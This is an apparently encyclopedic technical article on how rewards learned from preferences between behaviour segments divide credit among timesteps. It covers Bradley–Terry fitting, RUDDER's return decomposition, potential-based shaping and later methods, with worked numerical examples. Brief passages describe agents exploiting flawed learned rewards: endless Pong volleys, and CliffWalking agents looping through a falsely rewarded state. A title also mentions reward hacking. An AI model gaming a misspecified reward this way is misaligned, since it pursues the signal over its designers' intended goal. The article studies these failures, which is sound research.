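# Uneven credit across timesteps in reward learning from segment preferences

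## How a choice between two segments becomes a reward for each step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, which leads to a new state. For a robot arm, the state might be the joint angles and the position of an object on the table, and the action might be a set of motor commands. The agent's policy gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step. The return of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its rewards, though most formulations shrink later rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay. The agent adjusts its policy to maximise the expected return.

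For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. People recognise the result they want but cannot easily express it in terms of the robot's sensors. Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead had a person watch two short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one, then fitted a reward function to many such choices. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to choose. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 choices did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Later researchers built on this method, now known as preference-based reinforcement learning, and also used it to fine-tune language models.

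Each clip is a segment, a short run of consecutive states and actions. Later experiments with simulated robots typically use segments of about 50 steps. The standard method learns a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this property. *Preference Transformer* (2023) instead lets the reward depend on earlier steps as well.

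### The Bradley–Terry model and the training loop

A formula has to connect the per-step rewards to the person's choice. Let R(A) be the predicted return of segment A, that is, the sum of the learned rewards over its steps. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that the person prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Dividing top and bottom by exp R(A) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))), the form that Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is one half when the returns are equal, and the curve flattens towards 0 and 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compared the model to chess ratings, where the gap in Elo points predicts who wins.

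The reward function is usually a neural network, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = −[y log P(A over B) + (1 − y) log P(B over A)],

averaged over all labelled pairs. Here y is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and one half for a tie. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the person made. Because the plain sum applies no discount within the clip, it treats the person as indifferent to when things happen, an assumption that Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote.

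Reward learning and policy learning then alternate. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard algorithms as a repeating cycle in which the agent collects experience and updates its policy to maximise the sum of the learned rewards, and the algorithm then refits the reward network to the labels. The algorithm also picks new pairs of segments for the labeller, often those on which several copies of the reward network disagree most. The alternation matters because a better policy reaches states that no earlier label covered. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all labels at the start of training, one agent for the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless volleys. In the offline variant, the experimenter fits the reward once to labelled segments from a fixed dataset and trains the policy on that dataset.

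Human answers are slow to collect, so most experiments replace the person with a scripted labeller, a program that uses the task's true reward function to pick the segment with the higher total reward.

### Why one label fits many rewards

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps were responsible for an outcome or a judgment. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't solve it, because the step rewards affect the loss only through their sum. Suppose segment A has three steps and a predicted return of 3, and segment B has a predicted return of 1. The difference is 2, so the model gives A a probability of about 0.88 of being chosen, and if the person did choose A, the loss is about 0.13. The probability and the loss are the same whether A's step rewards are (1,1,1) or (3,0,0). *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with pairs of five-step segments whose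 totals match but whose individual step values differ widely.

The derivative of the loss is just as uninformative. With respect to the reward of any one step in A it equals −(1 − 0.88), or −0.12, and for any step in B it is +0.12. Training therefore pushes every step of the preferred segment up by the same amount and every step of the other segment down by the same amount. In this sense the plain sum weights all steps equally. It does not force their rewards to be equal: adding the same increment to each element of (3,0,0) leaves the first step 3 ahead of the others. (In a neural network the steps share parameters, so the actual changes are less tidy.)

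Comparisons with another segment that contains some of the same steps can distinguish the two assignments. For example, segment C might consist of the last two steps of A and one step whose reward is 0. Since the reward is Markovian, those two steps keep their values, so C has a return of 2 under (1,1,1) but 0 under (3,0,0). The labeller would then pick C over B, which has a return of 1, with probability 0.73 under the first assignment and 0.27 under the second. Enough comparisons of this kind would determine which assignment is right.

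*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that segment comparisons can, in principle, determine the reward of every transition that can occur. The proof assumes that the labeller errs exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and that there are infinitely many comparisons between segments of every length, including single steps and empty segments. If the comparisons cover only whole trajectories from the starting states, the reward is not fully determined. Adding the change in some function of the state to each step's reward leaves every prediction the same, provided the function has the same value at every starting state. A labeller who never errs reveals less than a noisy one, because the choices show only which return is larger, not by how much. Skalse and colleagues left open what happens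 when the segments have a minimum or maximum length.

Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes the returns of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted preference stays the same. Lee and colleagues compare only segments of equal length. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero, noting that the comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward.

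Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that when labels are few, training settles more or less arbitrarily on one of the many reward functions that fit them, often one that has correct totals but distributes the reward wrongly within the segment and so fails on new behaviour. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards that a standard model had learned for a box-closing task and found them almost flat within each segment, unlike the true reward. They attributed this to the loss no longer changing the rewards once the preferred segment is ahead. That is too strong, because the gradient on each step's reward only shrinks, from a magnitude of 0.5 when the returns are equal to 0.12 at a gap of 2. But Lee and colleagues, who trained online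 with a scripted labeller, plotted learned rewards that followed the true ones reasonably well on a walking task and a manipulation task. Both experiments weight the steps equally, so the difference has to come from the data, the network and the training.

### Three places to change the credit

When the labels do not determine the per-step rewards, a method can add an assumption about which steps matter. The same assumption can enter the procedure at three points, and its effect depends on which one. Suppose the three steps of A have importance weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

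Verma and Metcalf keep the Bradley–Terry loss and add a penalty. They divide the segment's predicted return among its steps in proportion to their importance, and penalise the squared distance between each step's learned reward and its share. Dividing a return this way comes from RUDDER, a 2019 method for delayed rewards. The importance weights come from a world model, a network that predicts the next state, and measure how strongly that network draws on each earlier step. In the example the shares are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. They still add up to 3, so the preference probability stays at 0.88, but the mean squared distance from them is 0.38 for (1,1,1) and 0.78 for (3,0,0). The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both assignments, so the penalty makes the even one preferable.

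**The weights inside the preference model.** Gao and colleagues multiply each step's reward by its importance weight before summing, which gives a weighted Bradley–Terry model. Their weights depend on how closely a step resembles the nearest step in an expert's demonstration, and add up to one within each segment. The weighted return of A is now 1 for (1,1,1) and 1.8 for (3,0,0). If B has a third of a point at each step, the probability of choosing A is 0.66 for (1,1,1) and 0.81 for (3,0,0), so with the same three weights, a label in favour of A now supports (3,0,0) instead of (1,1,1). The update to each step's reward is also proportional to the step's weight, so the reward for the first step of A changes six times as much as the reward for the last.

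Such a model makes sense if people weigh moments unevenly. Gao and colleagues cite psychological evidence that a few decisive moments dominate human judgments. *B-Pref* includes a simulated "myopic" labeller that gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the first step of a 50-step segment has under 1% of the weight of the last. If the labeller adds up all steps equally, the weighted model is wrong and the error ends up in the fitted rewards. Another problem is that the policy then maximises the unweighted sum of rewards that were fitted using a weighted sum.

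Taranovic and colleagues change how the policy learns from the estimated scores, without resolving how credit divides among the steps. Their network scores a segment by summing estimated advantages (how much better each action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state). The policy then learns to imitate every action in a segment with a weight that grows exponentially with the whole segment's score. Because no single step's value is used, this avoids a mismatch between training on segments and querying on steps, but good and bad actions in the same segment get the same weight.

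### How long a segment should be

A shorter segment spreads each judgment over fewer steps, and at a length of one step the ambiguity disappears. There is also a statistical case for short segments. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a thumbs up or down for each segment, with a probability that follows the same S-shaped curve. Its upper bound on regret, the total shortfall against the best policy, grows with segment length L as exp(L·r/2), apart from slower-growing terms, where r is the largest possible size of a per-step reward. For r = 0.1, this factor is about 1.6 at 10 steps and 12 at 50. A matching lower bound shows that the exponential growth is unavoidable for any algorithm. Large totals lie on the flat part of the curve, where the feedback is nearly always the same and carries little information. *Reinforcement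 Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same pattern in experiments with 1 to 24 segments per episode. The result applies only partly to comparisons, because there the gap between two returns has to stay small, and two long segments from similar policies can have a small gap.

Labellers, however, need context. Christiano and colleagues found that their labellers took a while to understand even very short clips, and that longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. They chose the shortest clip length at which rating time grew in proportion to length. In their formal test, single frames also did much worse than clips on the robotics tasks. But that test used 700 answers from a scripted labeller, which needs no context, so the loss must come from how little behaviour each label covered.

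The same confusion affects other comparisons of segment length. *LEMUR* (2026) tested segments of 50, 35 and 1 steps with 300 queries per labeller. It found that performance held up at the shorter lengths but was somewhat better at longer ones, and it tentatively attributes the gain to context. But 300 queries of 50 steps cover fifty times as much behaviour as 300 queries of one step. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tried lengths from 1 to 20 with synthetic labels and found a modest improvement with length. It suggests that longer segments may give information that is harder to use but covers more transitions.

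*SP3O* (2026) holds the total number of steps that the labeller views constant, which is the fairer comparison, so doubling the segment length halves the number of pairs. Very short segments work poorly because the labeller must guess what would happen after the clip ends, and long ones because a few noisy returns give a poor estimate of the policy's value. The best length is in between and depends on how good the labeller's guesses are. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the longest possible segments, asking for comparisons of whole trajectories, to limit the damage from a wrong model of human judgment.

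### Speed and faithfulness

Uneven credit could help in two ways, which need separate evidence. It could speed up learning, so that the agent needs fewer labels and fewer environment steps before its policy does well under the true reward. It could also make the learned reward more faithful, so that it agrees better with the true reward at each step, or at least in how it ranks behaviour.

An agent can perform well even when its learned reward differs from the true one. With 1,400 scripted labels, the agents of Christiano and colleagues did slightly better on the robotics tasks than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the learned function helped by departing from the true one and giving positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. In the offline setting, a good score can be even weaker evidence that the learned reward is accurate. Gao and colleagues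 avoided D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, for their main tests because earlier work had shown that policies trained on it can reach high returns even when the rewards are wrong.

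## What the theory of return decomposition guarantees

A reward that is wrong at individual steps can still lead to the best policy. In *RUDDER* ("return decomposition for delayed rewards"), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved a condition under which it always does. Their setting has no preferences, and the agent receives the true total reward of each episode (one complete run of the task) only at the end. Return decomposition means learning to predict the total reward of a sequence and giving each step its contribution to the prediction. Verma and Metcalf adapted the idea to preferences by dividing a segment's predicted return according to a world model's attention.

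### Why a late reward slows learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. It is the sum of the expected immediate reward and the expected future reward. When the whole reward arrives at the end of the episode, the immediate part is zero until the last step, so the agent has to learn the value of every earlier action from the future part.

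Monte Carlo methods estimate a Q-value by averaging the returns that followed the action, but each return also reflects everything else that happened before the end. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer who wants to know whether repairing a certain brand pays off. The profit on each watch also depends on delivery costs unrelated to the brand, so the repairer needs many sales before those costs average out. Temporal-difference methods instead move each estimate towards the immediate reward plus the estimate for the next step. In the simplest version, the effect of a late reward moves back only one step per update.

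Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that the number of updates a temporal-difference method needs to correct its initial bias grows exponentially with the reward delay. For Monte Carlo methods, they proved that noise in a delayed reward affects a number of states that grows exponentially with the delay at first, then linearly once most states are affected.

RUDDER moves the reward to the steps that changed the expected return. If the expected future reward is then zero at every step, the Q-value equals the expected immediate reward, which the agent can estimate by averaging.

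### Return-equivalence

Moving reward between timesteps must not change which policies are best. Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are strictly return-equivalent if the expected return also matches for every sequence of states and actions. Reward redistribution divides each sequence's return among its steps, so the returns match by construction.

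*RUDDER* proves in Theorem 1 that the process with the delayed reward and the process with the redistributed reward have the same optimal policies. This holds because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and redistribution does not change any policy's expected return.

The theorem holds for any division of the return among the steps, as long as the shares add up to the total. If a three-step sequence has a total of 3, the shares could be (1,1,1) or (3,0,0), and a step that did nothing could get a large share. The division affects only how fast the agent learns. Return-equivalence is therefore no evidence that the steps with large shares were the ones that mattered. It also doesn't ensure that the agent will find an optimal policy, because learning can settle on a stable policy that is not optimal, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out.

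The result also depends on two conditions that are easy to violate in practice. The shares must add up to the right total in every sequence the agent might produce, including sequences absent from earlier data, and the agent must not discount later rewards. Suppose policy A earns 1.0 in a ten-step episode and policy B earns 0.9. If both rewards arrive at step 10, an agent that discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step values them at 0.39 and 0.35, and prefers A. If a redistribution moves B's reward to step 1 and leaves A's at step 10, the values are 0.39 and 0.90, and the agent prefers B. Most practical algorithms do discount, though usually less steeply.

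### The optimal division and why it is not Markovian

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the later shares is zero. Their Theorem 2 covers redistributions in which the share of a step depends on that step and the one before it. For a given policy, such a redistribution is optimal exactly when

E[share of step t] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁),

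where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and Q is the Q-value in the original problem with the delayed reward. The share of a step is thus the change that it makes to the expected outcome. Added up over the sequence, the differences cancel except for the last Q-value, which is the expected return once the whole sequence is known. The expected later shares are zero because a Q-value already includes everything that the agent could predict about the rest of the episode.

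According to Theorem 3, the Q-value in the redistributed problem then equals the expected immediate share, which is Q(s, a) − ψ(s). Here ψ(s) is the average Q-value of the step before state s. It doesn't depend on the action, so subtracting it leaves the ranking of actions in each state unchanged. The agent can therefore find the better action by comparing average immediate rewards, without looking ahead.

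This optimal reward is in general not Markovian. Suppose a game gives a return of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a player in position X wins half the time. One route leads to X with probability 0.4 and otherwise to certain defeat, so its Q-value is 0.2. Another leads to X with probability 0.4 and otherwise to certain victory, so its Q-value is 0.8. A player who reaches X should receive a reward of +0.3 after the first route and −0.3 after the second. The state and action at X are the same either way, so no function of the current state and action can give both rewards.

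In the general proof, the requirement of zero expected future reward becomes P·r = 0, where r lists the expected rewards at the next step and P holds the probabilities of reaching each next state and action. If the columns of P are linearly independent, the only solution is r = 0, which leaves no reward to distribute. The Bellman equation, which ordinary algorithms use to link the Q-values of successive steps, then no longer holds. A reward model that takes only the current state and action as input therefore cannot, in general, reproduce the division of reward that makes learning fastest. The Q-values also depend on the policy, so the optimal shares change as the policy improves, and RUDDER has to keep revising its redistribution during training.

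### How RUDDER computes the shares

The agent doesn't know the Q-values in advance because it is still learning them. RUDDER approximates their differences with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. After each step, the LSTM learns to predict the episode's total return, and the step's share of the return is the change in that prediction. If the predictions after four steps are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, the shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.5.

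These shares add up to the final prediction, which may differ from the actual return. If the episode returned 0.9, RUDDER adds a correction of −0.1 after the last step, which keeps the redistributed problem strictly return-equivalent even when the network is inaccurate. An inaccurate network still creates misleading signals, however. If the true expectation stays at 0.5 but the predictions run 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, one step wrongly receives 0.1 and the next −0.1. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that an LSTM is less prone to this than a network that makes a fresh prediction from each state, because consecutive LSTM predictions share the same memory and their errors tend to cancel.

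They also considered two other ways of measuring contributions. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the prediction along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the prediction backwards through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that produced it. Both can use later steps to score an earlier one, so the same step may receive different shares in different episodes. This variation makes the reward noisier, which is why they preferred differences of predictions.

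Any of these methods can go wrong through "explaining away". For the delayed reward to be Markovian, the last state has to contain a record of everything that contributed to the reward, as when the last frame of a video game shows the final score. A network can then predict the return from that state alone and give no credit to the actions that earned it. To prevent this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between successive state-action pairs instead of the pairs themselves. For Atari video games, the input is the pixel-by-pixel difference between two frames, together with the current frame. The argument assumes that the differences are statistically independent, so that none of them can store the contribution of an earlier one. Differences between real game frames are unlikely to satisfy this assumption exactly.

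### What the delayed-reward experiments found

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of the older methods. In one of them, The Choice, only the first action matters. It sends the agent into one of two branches, one of which gives a bonus. The agent then moves at random, and the number of times it visits certain states adds noise to the final reward. The researchers counted the episodes each method needed before it reliably chose the better branch, and reported means over 100 runs.

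| Delay (steps) | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with eligibility traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

Q-learning is a temporal-difference method, and eligibility traces let each update reach back over several steps. RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay. At 10 steps it was about 3 times as fast as Monte Carlo and 19 times as fast as Q-learning, and at 35 steps about 13 and 100 times as fast. The authors describe the advantage over Q-learning as exponential in the delay, but in these figures it grows more slowly. Each extra five steps of delay multiplied Q-learning's time by a smaller factor than the last, from 1.74 down to 1.25, whereas exponential growth would keep the factor constant.

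A second task, Trace-Back, compares RUDDER with potential-based shaping, which adds the change in some function of the state to the reward. The best policy moves up and then right, which loses 50 points at once and earns 150 at the end of a 20-step episode. Any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned the best policy significantly faster than every shaping method. The comparison omits Monte Carlo, which solves this task very quickly according to the paper's appendix. RUDDER was also the fastest in the third task, where an agent on a grid must defuse a bomb instead of collecting small rewards for running away from it.

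The gain was smaller on Atari games. The RUDDER paper compared PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, with and without RUDDER on 52 games, training each version with three random seeds per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and plain PPO on 20. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and plain PPO on 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. The clear improvements came on four games selected for their delayed rewards: Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest. The paper cautions that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed, because training the LSTM takes time and the redistribution can introduce spurious rewards. This matters for segment preferences, where each judgment covers perhaps 50 steps rather than a whole game.

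### Fitting a Markovian reward by least squares

RUDDER's shares depend on the history of the episode. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, worked with a simpler version, which they credit to Efroni, Merlis and Mannor. It fits a reward function r̂(s, a) of the current state and action by minimising

L = average over episodes of (observed return − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))².

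Return decomposition works only if a sum of per-step rewards can approximate the return, as it can for the distance a robot runs or the number of products a machine makes. It has the same structure as the Bradley–Terry model, but with an observed total in place of a comparison between two totals. As in that model, a total doesn't determine how reward is divided among the steps. The rewards (1,1,1) and (3,0,0) fit an observed total of 3 equally well, and only overlap with other episodes can distinguish them.

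If the learned reward fit the return of every possible sequence exactly, it would be strictly return-equivalent to the true reward, and Theorem 1 of *RUDDER* would apply. If the predicted return is instead off by at most ε on every sequence, the expected return of any policy is also off by at most ε, and the policy that is best under the learned reward has a true expected return within 2ε of the optimum. But training only reduces the average error on episodes the agent has already produced. A new policy can reach states where the error is much larger, so Ren and colleagues alternate reward learning with policy learning, as preference-based methods do.

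Their own method, randomized return decomposition, began as a way to save computation. Evaluating the sum for a 1,000-step episode means running the reward network 1,000 times for a single label. They instead sample K of the T steps at random, add up the predicted rewards of those steps and multiply by T/K:

L_rand = average over episodes and samples of (observed return − (T/K) · Σ r̂ over the sampled steps)².

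The scaled sum is right on average, but it varies with the sample, and squaring the error turns that variation into an extra cost. Theorem 1 of their paper gives the exact amount:

L_rand = L + average over episodes of T² · Var(r̂) · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the predicted rewards within the episode. The second term penalises uneven credit. For a three-step episode with a return of 3, the rewards (1,1,1) cost nothing whatever the sample size. The rewards (3,0,0) have a variance of 2, so they cost 18 when K = 1, 4.5 when K = 2 and nothing when K = 3. The standard setting in the experiments, K = 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, still penalises unevenness heavily. In a full-length episode, step rewards with a standard deviation of only 0.1 cost as much as an error of about 12 in the predicted return.

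At K = T the penalty disappears, leaving plain least squares. At K = 1 the method becomes uniform redistribution, which gives every step of an episode an equal share of the return. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng had proposed uniform redistribution in 2020, without the division by T. The learned reward can still vary within an episode, because a state-action pair that appears in several episodes receives the average of its shares. Suppose two five-step episodes return 10 and 0 and have exactly one state-action pair in common. That pair gets a reward of 1, the average of 2 and 0. The other four steps get 2 each in the first episode and 0 in the second. The learned rewards now add up to 9 and 1. The better episode still ranks first, but averaging equal shares into a Markovian reward has broken return-equivalence.

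### How much the smoothing penalty contributes

Ren and colleagues tested the variance penalty on MuJoCo locomotion tasks, in which simulated robots learn to run or swim, and gave the agent its total reward only at the end of each episode. They compared the standard method, which includes the penalty, with a version that subtracts an estimate of it and so optimises the plain least-squares loss. In most environments the standard method learned from fewer environment steps and ended with a better policy. They reported learning curves over 30 runs but no summary figure for the size of the gain.

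They also varied K from 1 to 128. Larger values generally did better, so the strongest penalty, uniform redistribution, was not the best choice. Beyond K = 64 the gains were marginal except on HalfCheetah, whose episodes never end early and are therefore the longest on average. Each training batch contained 256 steps regardless of K, so a larger K also meant fewer episodes per batch. A batch held 256 samples at K = 1 but only 4 at K = 64. The experiment can't separate the effect of a weaker penalty from that of less varied batches.

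A moderate preference for even credit thus helped more than a complete one in these tasks. Ren and colleagues took this to suggest that the smoothed reward approximates the true objective better. But they measured the policy's performance, not how well the learned rewards matched the true ones at each step, and they offered another explanation, that the penalty may simply make the gradient estimates less noisy.

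### Potential-based shaping

An older guarantee allows a reward to change without any division of a total. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential-based shaping in 1999. A designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode the added terms cancel in sequence, leaving only the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the change is the same for every policy and the optimal policies stay the same.

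Unlike the argument for return-equivalence, the argument for potential-based shaping works with discounting, and it holds for any potential. But shaping allows fewer changes to the reward than redistribution does. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that shaping is a special case of redistribution once the potentials at both ends are adjusted so that the added terms sum to zero. A redistribution need not be a difference in potentials, and its shares can depend on the whole history.

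The two can coincide. In the four-step example, suppose the potential is 0 at the start and the end, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three steps. Without discounting, the added terms are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and −0.5. Adding the delayed reward of 1 at the last step gives the agent 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, which are RUDDER's shares. They match because the potential equals the expected return, which is what the agent is trying to learn. With other potentials, some of the delayed reward stays at the end, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that learning can still be exponentially slow.

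Potential-based shaping also limits what least squares can recover. If transitions are deterministic, adding the change in a potential to each step's reward leaves every episode's return unchanged, as long as the potential is zero at the start and end of the episode. A model that fits the returns perfectly may therefore still be wrong at individual steps, although Ren and colleagues expect the fitted rewards to approach the true ones as data accumulate, provided that the return is a sum of per-step rewards. Skalse and colleagues found much the same ambiguity in comparisons of whole trajectories. It is harmless for an agent that doesn't discount, because both rewards have the same optimal policies.

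### Later methods with weaker guarantees

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, tried to combine RUDDER's use of history with a Markovian reward. Their method, Diaster, trains a recurrent network to assign a reward to any stretch of an episode. Training cuts the episode at a random point and pushes the rewards of the two parts to sum to the return. A step's raw share of the return is the reward for the episode through that step minus the reward for the episode through the previous step. A second network then learns to predict this share from the current state and action alone, which amounts to averaging it over the histories that lead there.

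Lin and colleagues proved that, if the first network fits the returns, the averaged reward has the right expected total for the policy that produced the histories. They also showed that the resulting Q-values differ from the true ones by an amount that depends only on the state, so the ranking of actions in each state is unchanged. This guarantee is weaker than return-equivalence, which holds for every policy. In the game with position X, the average share at X is 0 if players arrive equally often by both routes. If the policy begins to favour the first route, the average moves towards +0.3, and the second network has to relearn it.

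When Lin and colleagues removed the second network, which does the averaging, and trained the policy on the raw, history-dependent shares, performance fell on all four MuJoCo tasks they tried. They attribute this to the instability that a non-Markovian reward causes in standard algorithms. So an ordinary agent may learn better from a Markovian approximation than from the theoretically optimal division, which depends on history. They also varied the number of cuts and found that one or five worked best. Performance was poor with no cuts, where the network fits only the total, and with a cut after every step, where the method reduces to step-by-step least squares. In tests on seven tasks with five seeds each, Diaster beat RUDDER on every task. It also learned faster than uniform redistribution and randomized return decomposition on most tasks, though not on HumanoidStandup.

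*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (Holmes and Chi, 2025) introduces ARES, a method that lacks the guarantee because nothing forces its rewards to add up to the return. ARES trains a transformer to predict the return of recorded episodes. A transformer is a network that combines the elements of a sequence using learned weights, called attention weights. To score a step, ARES sets all the attention weights behind the final prediction to zero except the one for that step, and takes the network's output as the reward. It stores these rewards in a table, and during training the agent looks up the entry closest to its current state and action. Holmes and Chi describe the method as "justified purely by the practical results". It works offline, with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and even with episodes from an agent that acted at random. The closest related method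 they name is Attention Based Credit, which does something similar for language models.

Holmes and Chi describe a failure that the guarantee prevents. In a grid task called CliffWalking, they added 100 points for reaching the goal, which made some episode totals positive. A method that mistakenly gives a positive reward to some other state then traps the agent, which enters that state repeatedly. They found that agents trained with LSTM-based shaping methods fell into this loop. Potential-based shaping cannot create the loop, because without discounting the agent loses on leaving a state exactly what it gained on entering. An exact redistribution cannot create it either, because the redistributed rewards of a looping episode must still add up to its low total, a constraint that a fixed table of rewards lacks.

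Holmes and Chi tested ARES in 13 combinations of task and algorithm, with ten runs each. With data from an agent in training, the shaped rewards brought performance close to that of an agent with the true immediate rewards in ten of the 13. With data from random behaviour, the shaped rewards beat the delayed reward in seven, roughly matched it in four and did worse in two. Holmes and Chi list the unevenness as a limitation, noting that ARES did well on Walker2d and badly on HalfCheetah, although the two tasks have the same number of dimensions. They attribute this at least partly to the difficulty of the problem when a method assumes nothing about the data or the setting. A more specific reason may be that a Walker2d episode ends when the robot falls, so almost any positive reward per step teaches it to stay upright. HalfCheetah and Swimmer episodes always run to full length, and the rewards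 from random data brought no improvement in any of the four combinations with those tasks. Training an agent with the same positive reward at every step would test this explanation, but Holmes and Chi did not do this. They also did not compare ARES with uniform redistribution or randomized return decomposition, even though researchers had already tested both on rewards that arrive only at the end of an episode.

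## Why the guarantees weaken for rewards learned from preferences

The main theorem in *RUDDER*, that any division of a total keeps the same optimal policies, requires an observed total. A labeller who picks one segment over another does not give a total for either. Verma and Metcalf's method has to predict both totals with the same network whose per-step rewards it is trying to improve, and then fit one Markovian reward to all the shares. They note that earlier work on return redistribution divided known and usually stationary rewards, while they divide a predicted return. They do not prove that their method keeps the same optimal policies.

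The four failure cases below are new calculations from the published formulas, as are the other numerical examples in this section unless the text names a source. The four cases use two-step segments so that readers can check them by hand. They show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### What comparisons can identify

A reward is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would determine it. Skalse and colleagues group together all rewards that would produce the same data. Unlimited data can identify the right group but cannot narrow the choice further. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward in the group works equally well for it, for example because they all have the same optimal policies.

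The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the gap between two segments' returns, so we can estimate that gap from many answers about the same pair. *SP3O* asks several evaluators about each pair and inverts the formula to get the gap. For example, if 73% choose A over B, A's return is about 1 higher. *SP3O* then trains the policy on these gaps without assigning a reward to any step.

When two segments were never compared directly, their relative totals depend on chains of comparisons between them. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed set of items, the scores are identifiable up to one additive constant if the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items. When a network computes the scores from features, as it does for segments, the links have to run through similar items. If labellers only ever compare poems with poems, the data cannot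 determine how a poem's score compares with a computer program's.

Recovering the reward for each step from segment totals requires segments that overlap. The proof by Skalse and colleagues also allows empty segments. An empty segment has a return of zero, so comparing it with a single step reveals that step's reward directly. Segments of one fixed length reveal less. Suppose a machine alternates between loading and cutting. Every two-step segment contains one step of each kind, so adding 1 to the reward for loading and subtracting 1 from the reward for cutting changes no total. Comparisons of two-step segments can't detect this error, but comparisons of three-step segments can. The error doesn't hurt an agent that runs the machine through whole cycles, but the individual rewards are still wrong.

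With one-step segments, there is no total to divide among timesteps. However, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that labels on single steps carry no information about how steeply to discount later rewards, and the discount can change which policy is best.

The labeller's errors matter too, because error-free choices show only which return is larger, not by how much. *Models of human preference* shows that this can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. A labeller who never errs ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the labels cannot determine which action is best. The usual scripted labeller never errs, so many simulated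 experiments rely on these less informative labels.

### Averaging rewards the steps that good and bad segments share

The first failure comes from fitting the shares with a reward that cannot depend on history. Take three segments, A = (x, g), B = (x, b) and C = (y, c), with true returns of 1, 0 and 0.3. The true rewards might be 0 for step x, 1 for g and 0 for b. Suppose the network starts with the correct returns and x has an importance weight of 0.8 in both A and B.

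The shares of A are then 0.8 for x and 0.2 for g, and both shares of B are 0. A Markovian reward must give x the same value in both segments, so the least-squares fit gives it 0.4, the average of 0.8 and 0. The fitted rewards for g and b are 0.2 and 0, so the return of B is now 0.4. Segment C keeps its return of 0.3 because neither of its steps appears elsewhere, so it now ranks below B even though it is the better segment.

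The weight on the shared step causes the reversal. With even weights, x would get 0.25 and B would stay just below C, and with a weight of 0.2, x would get 0.1. B overtakes C only when the weight of x exceeds 0.6. Weights that high are plausible when a world model supplies them. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Verma and Metcalf found that their model attended to the point where the character leaps from a platform. Good and bad jumps can start from the same spot.

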